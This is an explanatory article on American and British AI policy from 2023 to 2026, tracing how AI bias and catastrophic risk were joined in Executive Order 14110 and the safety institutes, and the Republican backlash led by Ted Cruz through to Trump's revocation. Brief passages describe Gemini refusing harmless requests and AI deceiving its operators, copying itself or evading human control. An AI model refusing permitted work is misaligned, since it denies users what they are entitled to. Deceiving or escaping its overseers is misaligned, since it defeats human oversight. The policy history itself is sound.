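# The partisan backlash against joining AI bias and catastrophic risk, 2024 to 2026

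## How AI bias and catastrophic risk came to share one policy

Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) grew largely out of two worries. The first is bias. Software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence can treat people worse because of their race or sex. The second is catastrophic risk. A powerful enough system could help someone kill a great many people, or could escape human control. From about 2019 some researchers argued for handling these worries together, and in autumn 2023 the American and British governments largely did so. From 2024 Republican politicians in the United States attacked the combination as "woke", and on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the main American executive order that contained it. It is unclear whether the link with bias caused the work on catastrophic risk to lose political support. The answer depends partly on how closely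 the two were linked to begin with.

### Two concerns and the people behind them

Some American courts consult software that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, drew on a 2016 investigation of such software by the news organisation ProPublica. She complained that racial bias in the ratings led to harsher sentences for Black Americans than for white Americans (Baum 2018, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*). Fairness work, the research and rules meant to find and reduce such bias and discrimination, is the core of AI ethics.

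Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, large-scale disruption or loss of human control, either through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. The usual example is someone with no training in biology who succeeds in making a dangerous pathogen as a weapon with an AI model's help. The worry about the system's own behaviour is older. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

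The sentencing software was already in use when Crawford wrote. The pathogen was a forecast, and so was the disobedient machine.

The two concerns attracted different people. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace the ethics camp to critical theory, the social study of science and research on algorithmic bias. They trace the other camp, which they call "alignment", to mid-century problems in control theory and to a community that wants to prevent human extinction. Many of its members belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Baum adds that the long-term view attracted philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and cosmologists such as Stephen Hawking. That view rests on the principle that future lives count as much as present ones. Baum finds it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to fight racial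 bias and others to set it aside for the sake of future generations.

Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps mainly to show how much the stereotypes leave out, but the grievances they collect were real. Fairness researchers complained that talk of extinction rested on hype, came from a narrow and mostly white male group, and drew money and regulators away from existing harms. People in the alignment camp replied that their critics dismissed the danger without sound arguments and often with insults. Much of the dispute reflected a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI was. The alignment camp thought it likely if the technology kept advancing, while fairness researchers thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Some critics had also dismissed the fairness researchers' concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", so politicians were not the only people who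 suspected that fairness work was partisan.

### The argument for bridging

Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers had reacted badly to warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The field had a history of promising human-level machines and failing to deliver, and each failure had hurt it. In a later paper, Baum quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who said colleagues avoided the subject because they did not want to "risk losing our respectability". Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

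Baum advised people who wanted AI researchers to care about consequences to begin with discrimination, military uses and the safety of self-driving cars, because those issues were easier to "sell" and did not depend on any speculative machine. Courts already use biased sentencing scores, for example, and a statistician can count their errors by race. He reasoned that if caring about consequences became a lasting norm, researchers would apply it to advanced AI once it arrived, and some of them, having started to think about ethics, would come to care about future generations sooner. Likewise, lawyers who had learned the technical details for current cases, and governments that had hired AI experts to deal with them, would be readier for harder ones.

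Baum called this a win for both sides, and it may have been. A fairness researcher could also read it as a plan to recruit people to work on catastrophic risk by first discussing sentencing scores with them.

The link also had a more intellectual version, which did not depend on anyone's reputation. A scoring system trained on arrest records predicts arrests, even though its makers wanted to know about crime. Pursuing the measured goal in place of the intended one is a small example of what the alignment camp fears from far more capable systems. How much this example proves is disputed. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) treats as an open question whether the failures of present systems are miniature versions of the later problem or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. Baum offers one encouraging precedent, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on preventing unintended harm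 from AI. Its examples were near-term, but Amodei considered the problems relevant to advanced systems too, and by his account people from both factions praised it.

In 2019 a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, invited a contribution from Stephen Cave and from Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their two-page paper, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave bridging its name and called the divide between the two camps "a mistake". It offered each side a reason to read the other's work. Those who worry about the distant future should attend to the present, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape what happens later. Those who worry about the present could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. The first reason seems stronger, because the second relies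 on fairness researchers using forecasts that many of them did not believe.

Charlotte Stix, who was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas, who worked at the Cambridge centre, turned this into a political strategy. They assumed that a community has much more influence on policy when it acts as "a united front". If the two camps quarrelled in public, policymakers might see them as rival interest groups and discount both. They also thought time was short, because a shift in political mood could make progress much harder.

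They drew their evidence from history. Nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly in 2003 and missed a chance to shape policy. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, and policymakers listened to them. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems held a common position through the 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. These cases support uniting behind one demand more strongly than they support joining two different demands, which is how most people outside the field saw bias and catastrophic risk.

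Stix and Maas answered this with an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people support the same policy for different reasons. It suits situations where people are unlikely to settle the underlying dispute soon but some practical matter cannot wait. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the standard example. For AI, this meant looking for measures that both camps already wanted. One candidate was norms for publishing risky research, which some people would support for fear of misinformation and crime, and others for fear of what the open development of advanced AI could lead to. Stix and Maas also named the regulation of military AI, measures against AI-made disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that steer what people see and do.

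They listed three weaknesses themselves:

- The agreement could prove brittle, because nobody would have established where it stopped.
- It was a stopgap, and agreeing early might cut short a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy.
- If people drafted it sloppily, it would shrink to vague principles with no policy attached, which Stix and Maas considered the worst outcome of all.

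Stix and Maas worried about a split between the camps and about a general change of mood, but they did not discuss the chance that one camp's political opponents would come to oppose the other camp too.

### Eight days in the autumn of 2023

The two camps were further apart than ever when governments took up the idea. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their largest models for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and an angry response from researchers who thought it put speculation ahead of harms the industry was already causing. Hundreds of AI experts then signed a shorter statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

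Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, quoted that statement in a speech on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned of chemical and biological weapons and, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", of losing control of AI completely, though he told listeners not to lose sleep over it. He also announced a UK AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for dangers ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the gravest risks. So in Britain the joint remit came from the political right, although the combination is sometimes described as a project of the left.

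Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, came to London for the AI safety summit Sunak was about to host at Bletchley Park, and spoke at the US embassy on 1 November. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with the summit's own subject, cyberattacks and AI-made bioweapons that could endanger millions, and agreed that these could be called "existential threats". She then described smaller-scale harms: an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, an abusive partner threatens a woman with fake explicit photographs, and a young father goes to prison because biased facial recognition misidentified him. After each example, she asked whether the harm was not also existential for the person or family concerned. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to all of humanity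 to threats against individuals.

Baum had expected concern about present harms to draw attention to distant ones. In London, mostly the reverse happened. Catastrophic risk was already the subject of a summit and had the attention of heads of government, and Harris used that attention to raise the issue of bias.

Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) included both bias and catastrophic risk in a single paragraph on the institute's founding remit. The institute was to create guidelines, tools and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities", and to write technical guidance for regulators on issues including watermarks for AI-made content, privacy, and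 "identifying and mitigating against harmful algorithmic discrimination".

The summit's agenda was narrower than either speech. The UK government's guidance for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the main agenda to misuse and loss of control. It named bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation as real risks but left them to other international processes and domestic policy. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating that work and to keep the meeting small, at about 100 people.

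Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. One paragraph lists human rights, fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation" among the matters that need attention, and calls them all "critically important". The next warns that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. But the signatories' working agenda covered only frontier risk, through shared scientific study of the dangers, safety testing, and national policies based on the results.

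Sunak launched the UK institute on 2 November, as the summit closed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early testing. One is whether a system could help malicious actors, for example with advice on biology or hacking. Another is societal impact, which includes "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The other two are the strength of a system's safeguards and the abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe.

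In the foreword, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan made the respectability argument almost explicitly. Donelan wrote that some of the risks "already manifest as harms to people today". Others were more contentious, and on those Donelan quoted I.J. Good, a former Bletchley codebreaker: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The institute's job was to move the discussion from speculation towards evidence.

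### What Executive Order 14110 contained

President Biden had signed the most detailed of these documents, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), two days before Harris spoke. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress and which a later president can revoke. This one runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and opens with eight principles. The first is that AI must be "safe and secure", and it lists pressing dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The fourth is that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and it cites an earlier Biden order on racial equity.

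Section 4 of Biden's order covers catastrophic risk and depends on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which had been a topic for philosophers and science-fiction writers not many years before.

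Within 90 days the Commerce Department was to require the developers of such models to report to the government:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous behaviour.

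The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a national defence statute. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23, a thousandth as many, if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in about eleven and a half days, also had to report them. Section 4.2 required disclosure but did not require a licence to train or release a model.

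NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, extend its existing risk-management framework to generative AI, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help make test environments available. The Energy Department was to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats in model outputs, and the White House science office was to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

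Section 7, on equity and civil rights, gave duties to different agencies and relied mostly on existing anti-discrimination law. The Attorney General was to coordinate enforcement and report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing, the kind of software Crawford had written about. The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department was to do the same for tenant screening. Agencies that ran public benefits were to look for unjust denials and let people appeal to a human being. Most of these duties fell on government bodies, and none affected who could train a large model.

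On paper, sections 4 and 7 were nearly separable, and a lawyer could have struck out either one and left the other in working order. Stix and Maas had wanted both camps to support the same measure for different reasons. Most of Biden's order instead combined separate measures for each camp in one document.

The two concerns overlapped in a few places. The order defines red-teaming as testing for flaws that include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour and misuse. The interim list of test results that companies had to report covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication, but not bias. Bias could still have been added later through NIST's guidelines. Section 8's "AI safety program" for hospitals was to track clinical errors, including harm "through bias or discrimination", so that section already used "safety"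 in Harris's broad sense.

Little of this was in force by the end of 2023. The reporting requirement was due in late January 2024, NIST's guidelines in July, and the Attorney General's report on criminal justice in the last week of October, days before the presidential election.

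## How Republican critics linked the two in 2024

During 2024, Republican critics of AI policy came to treat fairness work and catastrophic risk as a single project of the left. One agency handled both, and officials and companies called both "safety". Critics also suspected the people behind both of wanting to control what Americans could say or which firms could compete. The shared agency and terminology were facts, but the motive was an accusation, with much better evidence for some parts than for others.

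### Two meanings of "safety"

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Users soon found that it drew Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and apparently would not draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) listed Elon Musk among the critics who called the company "woke". By 22 February Google had stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

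Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) conceded in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". The Decoder (2024) quoted the company's explanation that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had overlooked cases "that should clearly not show a range". The company also explained that the system had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

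The pictures were the critics' strongest example because anyone could look at them and Google admitted the fault. The company had made its product less truthful in pursuit of a social aim. The episode was weaker evidence about government policy, because Biden's order did not tell companies whom to depict and NIST did not release its guidelines until five months later. But it did support the worry that companies that already overcorrected might do so even more if officials pressed them to reduce "bias".

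The episode also helps explain why the word "safety" caused so much confusion. After a model's main training, developers tune it to prefer some answers and refuse others. They use much the same methods to stop a chatbot from repeating slurs or explaining how to make a nerve agent, and they tend to call both safety. Most users never ask about nerve agents, so they encounter AI safety when a chatbot refuses some other request, often on a subject where they disagree with the company.

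Some people who worried about extinction had predicted this confusion in 2022, when image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion were new. They warned that companies were damaging the reputation of extinction-risk research by calling content filters "AI safety". They thought the public saw the filters as censorship, or as a way to avoid lawsuits while claiming to protect people. They feared that conservatives and libertarians who already distrusted large technology companies might conclude that the whole field existed to put left-wing values into machines. They proposed using separate names for reducing bias and preventing extinction, and wanted companies to be more honest about their fear of being sued.

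The evidence for this warning was a handful of hostile social media posts, and others in the same community doubted it. They replied that the quarrel between the ethics and alignment camps was older and much broader than any dispute over filters, and that people on the left also resented filters, for example when they blocked sex education. Two years later, Republican senators did attack concerns about AI bias and catastrophic risk together, which is some evidence for the warning, but filters were only a small part of what they attacked.

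### One agency for both

In Washington, NIST worked on both AI bias and catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order had asked it for guidelines on dangerous capabilities, and the founding remit of its US AI Safety Institute also covered discrimination. In late July 2024, NIST published a risk framework for generative AI. The risks it lists include help with making chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias, and the environmental impact of running large models.

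Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, brought up the framework within days. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he complained that it cited "extraordinary" risks, including misinformation, environmental impacts and the "amplification and exacerbation" of historical biases. The examples MeriTalk reported did not include weapons. He also objected that Biden had put NIST in charge of "guiding all other Federal agencies and private industry" on standards for regulating AI.

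NIST cannot compel a company to do anything. Cruz disputed that such guidance is truly voluntary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, his statement to a hearing earlier in July. He called it "supposedly-optional" and said that some of the bureaucrats who wrote it had recently worked for the companies concerned. "Supposedly-optional" is a reasonable description of NIST's guidance, since other agencies and large customers can make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business.

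In November 2024 Cruz applied the same reasoning to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, when he asked the Attorney General to investigate whether it should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* reproduces much of his letter. Cruz wrote that the Centre claimed to deal with the dangers of AI but "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". His evidence was that the Centre counted unemployment and inequality among the risks.

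The rest of the letter concerns a conference on safety frameworks for frontier AI, which the Centre was hosting with the UK institute, and NIST's draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models, which cite the Centre several times. Cruz also noted that the Centre belonged to the US institute's consortium. Nearly all of this was catastrophic-risk work, but Cruz called it social policy on the basis of two words from a longer list of risks.

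### Speech and market power

At the July hearing, Cruz said that officials who spoke of stopping "bias", "misinformation" or "discrimination" in AI were using "code for 'speech police.'" In the same statement, he complained that the administration relied on "hysterical, doomsday prophecies" to justify federal control. Read together, these remarks present warnings of catastrophe as an excuse for policing speech.

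Cruz's other explanation was regulatory capture, in which large firms get the government to write rules that suit them and keep out smaller rivals. This was part of a broader case against regulation that he had made that March with Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, in an article called "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes how the article opens by praising President Clinton's "hands-off approach" to the early internet, which Cruz and Gramm credited with extraordinary growth. Kraus grants the argument some weight but notes that Clinton's government also took Microsoft to court and signed a law protecting children's privacy online. The comparison with the early internet would count against almost any new AI rule, whether it concerned bias, bioweapons or something else.

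Cruz had disliked both sets of concerns before Biden's order joined them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth* contains his statement to a hearing in September 2023, the month before Biden signed the order. He attacked "Terminator-style fearmongering" and the licensing schemes that it might justify. He accepted that misinformation, discrimination and security were challenges, but had "a hard time viewing them as existential risks, or even worthy of new regulation". Seven weeks later, Harris argued in London that a harm like a wrongful imprisonment was existential for the person who suffered it. Cruz and Harris had therefore already taken opposite sides on whether discrimination could count as an existential risk.

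The party adopted the complaint about left-wing ideas in its 2024 platform. Its executive committee voted for the text on 8 July and convention delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In the platform's two sentences on AI, quoted by the Washington Examiner, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous" and said held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the people developing AI. They promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

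The platform does not identify the left-wing ideas. A critic could have pointed to some of the order's early results, which Defense One (2024) summarised that week: safeguards for the government's own use of AI in areas such as public benefits, and a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. But the pledge covered the whole order, including developers' duty to share safety test results. The platform's other reason for repeal, that the order held back innovation, would have applied to the testing rules even if the order had never mentioned race.

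A third complaint was about procedure. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, the free-market think tank's Adam Thierer called the platform an unsurprising response to Biden claiming so much authority over AI by himself. Thierer said Biden's order "quickly politicized this issue" and ended a growing bipartisan effort to pass legislation. On this view, an order confined to bioweapons might have provoked a similar reaction.

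Broadly, the critics argued that existing law already forbids discrimination, and Cruz named the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act as laws the government should simply enforce. They also argued that reducing a chatbot's bias means deciding which answers about race, sex and politics are acceptable, which the government should not do. Large firms, they said, can pay for compliance more easily than start-ups can, and a forecast of a danger that has never materialised can justify almost any rule, especially when the forecasters also sell the product.

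The speech argument is strong against official pressure on chatbots but much weaker against rules for the software that Biden's civil rights section mostly addressed, because a tenant-screening score, for example, isn't published as an opinion. The argument about salesmen also has a gap, because many academics with no product to protect warned of catastrophe, as did some company executives.

### Cruz's statement of 31 July 2024

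These arguments came together on 31 July, when the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend and vote on a long list of bills. The committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* contains Cruz's prepared remarks.

He began by presenting a choice between a European model of "government technocrats micro-managing AI businesses and industry" and entrepreneurial freedom, which he credited with making the American economy nearly 50 percent larger than the EU's. Kraus finds some support for the contrast. In a 2025 survey for a trade association, 59 percent of small European technology firms developing AI said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American ones. But most of the major European technology laws came after American companies had grown dominant, so they cannot explain much of the gap.

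Cruz then blamed the administration's AI actions, which he said were "led then by Vice President Harris". Biden had withdrawn from the election ten days earlier and Harris was the likely Democratic candidate, so her London speech was a more useful target than it had been in the spring.

Cruz then attributed the fear to "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs" who "hype up AI inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous". He said the existential dangers were "all theoretical; we've never actually seen such damage from AI". This was true in July 2024, and it is the most serious point in his statement. It settles less than it seems to, because nobody can wait for an extinction before deciding whether to prevent one. The bill in front of Cruz would also have paid for some of the missing evidence by having government laboratories test what models could do.

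In the scheme he described, the companies placed former employees in the executive branch and Congress, those people wrote the frameworks and bills, and the companies then applauded. He named no company or official.

In Cruz's account, the applause was for a new bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change", and from causing "the entire annihilation of the human race". Harris had presented a similar list approvingly in London. Cruz used his to invite conservatives to see the risk of extinction as just as partisan as the three familiar left-wing causes before it, and to see those causes as equally far-fetched.

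Cruz's list grouped annihilation with discrimination, but he objected to them for different reasons. He thought annihilation was imaginary. He did not think the same of discrimination, which he had called a challenge ten months earlier while pointing to the laws against it. He objected to new rules on discrimination because he thought they were unnecessary and that officials would use them to police speech.

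Cruz then turned to motive, saying that Big Tech and Big Government were getting together to protect "us rubes and plebes who cannot be trusted", and that this was really "regulatory capture". The insult links censors and monopolists in his argument, because on his account both look down on ordinary people.

Cruz said the result would be riches for consultants and protection for established companies, all based on an exaggeration "that would make Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov laugh". The two writers are an odd choice, since Clarke helped invent HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and many of Asimov's stories concern robots that obey their rules in ways nobody foresaw. Baum had hoped to avoid this kind of reaction by starting with present harms, but Cruz mentioned present harms in the same sentence as the distant one and still responded with ridicule.

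He then said China was "just as happy to sit back" while Congress handicapped American industry, and that laws should therefore be "incremental and targeted". His two examples of risks worth guarding against now were fake explicit images of real people, the subject of his Take It Down Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and "cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Powerful cyberattacks are one of the three dangers Biden's order used to define a dual-use model, so Cruz accepted at least part of the catastrophic-risk agenda when it was presented as a specific security problem.

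### The votes on S. 4178

The main AI bill that day was S. 4178, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. It would have given the US institute a basis in law. Without one, the institute would have little legal support if a new president canceled Biden's order. Cruz did not speak for all Republicans on the issue. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists four Republicans among the bill's nine sponsors: Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds. The others were Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the committee, three other Democrats and one independent.

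According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the amended bill called for government laboratories to test models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for anything that could help someone start a pandemic. Developers would take part voluntarily, and the AI Safety Institute would have no enforcement power.

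Cruz told the committee that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" under White House officials and "members of big tech". He had some evidence for the charge about big tech. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week. But a voluntary scheme is a poor way to shut out competitors, and companies may back one simply because it is milder than the alternatives.

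Cruz offered a series of amendments. Several that would have weakened Biden's order failed, according to MeriTalk. Amendments 4 and 5 passed, and their text is in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the version the committee later sent to the full Senate.

Amendment 4 became section 304. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to issue a directive on AI, forbidding any federal agency to "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" thirteen ideas. Nine of them concern race and sex in general, for example that one race is superior to another, that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist", or that people should feel guilt because of their race. They closely follow a list in President Trump's 2020 order on diversity training. The other four concern AI itself:

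- that developers should design systems "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts" on protected groups or other social categories;
- that they should modify input data for the same purpose;
- that they should assess a system's effects on equity before putting it to use;
- that agencies should review input data to make sure it fits their own view of bias or misinformation, and contains nothing contrary to the government's position.

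A disparate impact is a worse result for one group from a rule that does not mention the group. If a hiring program prefers applicants who live near the office, and the neighbourhood is mostly white, the program may reject more Black applicants even though it has no data on race. American employment law has recognised this kind of discrimination since 1971. Many conservatives object that the only sure way to equalise results is to treat individuals differently by race, which they regard as the real discrimination. People who do fairness work reply that a program can reproduce old discrimination without anyone intending it, and that nobody will notice unless somebody checks. Section 304 would have forbidden federal agencies even to recommend such checks.

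The ban covered every agency's AI policies, not just those of the US institute. A bill to authorise the testing of dangerous models would therefore also have blocked much of the civil rights section of Biden's order, while leaving the weapons tests in place. In effect, the committee voted to separate AI bias from catastrophic risk six months before Trump took office.

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, called section 304 "problematic", though it might have welcomed a bill that kept the weapons tests and dropped the dispute over race. It said such a broad restriction could keep agencies, including the US institute, from doing valuable research.

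Amendment 5 addressed the other alleged motive. It covered temporary fellows, meaning anyone who worked for an agency under the bill without being a federal employee. They would have had to certify that they would not perform "any inherently governmental functions", and inspectors would have audited every year how many there were, what they did and who paid them. The amendment matches Cruz's complaint about people from companies writing the rules. The Future of Life Institute worried that the amendment would deter the outside experts the testing programme needed.

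The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) recorded the vote on the amended bill as a voice vote, so no senator had to go on record for or against it. Democrats led the committee, and their reasons for letting section 304 through can only be inferred. The most likely reason is that they wanted the institute in law before the November election and thought the amendment an acceptable concession. The bill's sponsors could also still have tried to remove the section before a final vote. The amendment's wording may also have helped, since few senators would want to vote against a ban on telling people that one race is superior. MeriTalk's report on the amendment mentioned only that ban and the sentence about the United States being racist.

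A competing House bill, H.R. 9497, would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" with $10 million for its first year. The bill left the disputed word "safety" out of the center's name but used it in describing the center's mission. The Future of Life Institute somewhat preferred the Senate's name because other countries had already called their own bodies safety institutes.

Cantwell sent S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December 2024. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so the bill lapsed, along with section 304. Senators introduced a successor in February 2026. PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as bipartisan and as referred to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired by then.

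## What revoking Executive Order 14110 removed

When S. 4178 lapsed in January 2025, much of the federal work on bias and catastrophic risk still depended on Biden's order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, hours after taking office, as promised in the platform. A second order three days later dealt with what agencies had already done on Biden's instructions.

### Two orders in four days

The first, Executive Order 14148, revoked many of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. Trump later put the total at 78, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The Federal Register (2025) lists the AI order as item (ggg), between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

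The opening paragraph complains that under Biden, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) had corrupted institutions, border policy had endangered Americans, and "climate extremism" had raised prices and overburdened businesses with regulation. AI comes up only in the title of Biden's order. To put the revocations into effect, Trump told agency heads to immediately stop implementing "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". He also told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders, and his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of Biden's term.

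A NIST guideline or a budget-office memo generally stands until somebody withdraws it, even if the executive order behind it has been revoked. The second order, Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, mattered because it set up a review of all actions that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2025). Trump assigned the review to three officials: his science adviser, his national security adviser, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who held the new post of special adviser for AI and crypto. They were to identify anything that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy or stood in its way, and agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed. The three officials also had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

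Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025) described this as an instruction to review and freeze any policies from the old order. The text is narrower and requires action only on policies the reviewers object to. The difference may not have mattered much that week. In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), Eric Gastfriend, who ran the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said agencies had already frozen their work after the first order.

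The phrase that drew most attention is in the opening section, where Trump wrote that to keep its lead, America must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not define either term or give an example. FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work* linked the phrase to Cruz's complaint that Biden-era safety standards were "woke", and O'Brien and Parvini linked the order's language to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". Both readings are plausible, but the phrase describes AI systems, and it fits a chatbot or an image generator better than a federal guideline on tenant screening.

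It is also missing from the test the reviewers had to apply, which was to compare Biden's measures with the policy in section 2. That policy is to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Strictly, an official who wanted to withdraw a guideline on discrimination had to argue that it got in the way of one of those aims, though few officials would have found that hard.

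Trump's second order does not discuss catastrophic risk, either as a real danger or as an exaggerated one. It contains no reference to bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, and the word "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order. A reviewer could cite national security as a reason to keep the work on weapons, or competitiveness as a reason to end it.

### What was finished and what was still running

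People who followed the order closely thought revoking it changed little. O'Brien and Parvini reported that Biden had started a rush of studies across the government and that the work was "largely done". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* called the tasks in Biden's order "essentially completed" and concluded that repeal had "little substantive impact". The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), noted that, according to the Biden administration, agencies had met their goals except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025.

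Most instructions in Biden's order called for a single product, such as a report or a set of guidelines, and an agency that had delivered it had nothing left to do. O'Brien and Parvini named one major exception, the reporting duty for companies building the most powerful models. Those companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", so revoking the order ended a duty that would otherwise have continued.

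The second order exposed every finished document to review, so calling the work "largely done" was a little too reassuring. A guideline on fair hiring, for example, matters only while officials keep using it. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office under Biden, complained that agencies now had to re-examine work that was already helping people, with "an implicit intent" to undo it.

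| Part of Biden's order | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on dangerous capabilities | In force, but the detailed rule was only a proposal | Lapsed; a voluntary scheme covering cyber capabilities followed in 2026 |
| Guidelines and tools for testing models | Main guidelines finished | Open to review; testing continued at the US institute on a separate footing |
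| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Framework finished and tied to research funding | Outlasted the revocation; Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 and issued a stricter one in November 2026 |
| Civil rights guidance | Mostly finished | Lost the president's backing; the anti-discrimination statutes survived |
| Government's own use of AI | Two budget-office memos in force | Replaced in April 2025, without the separate duty on algorithmic discrimination |

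### Company reporting and model testing

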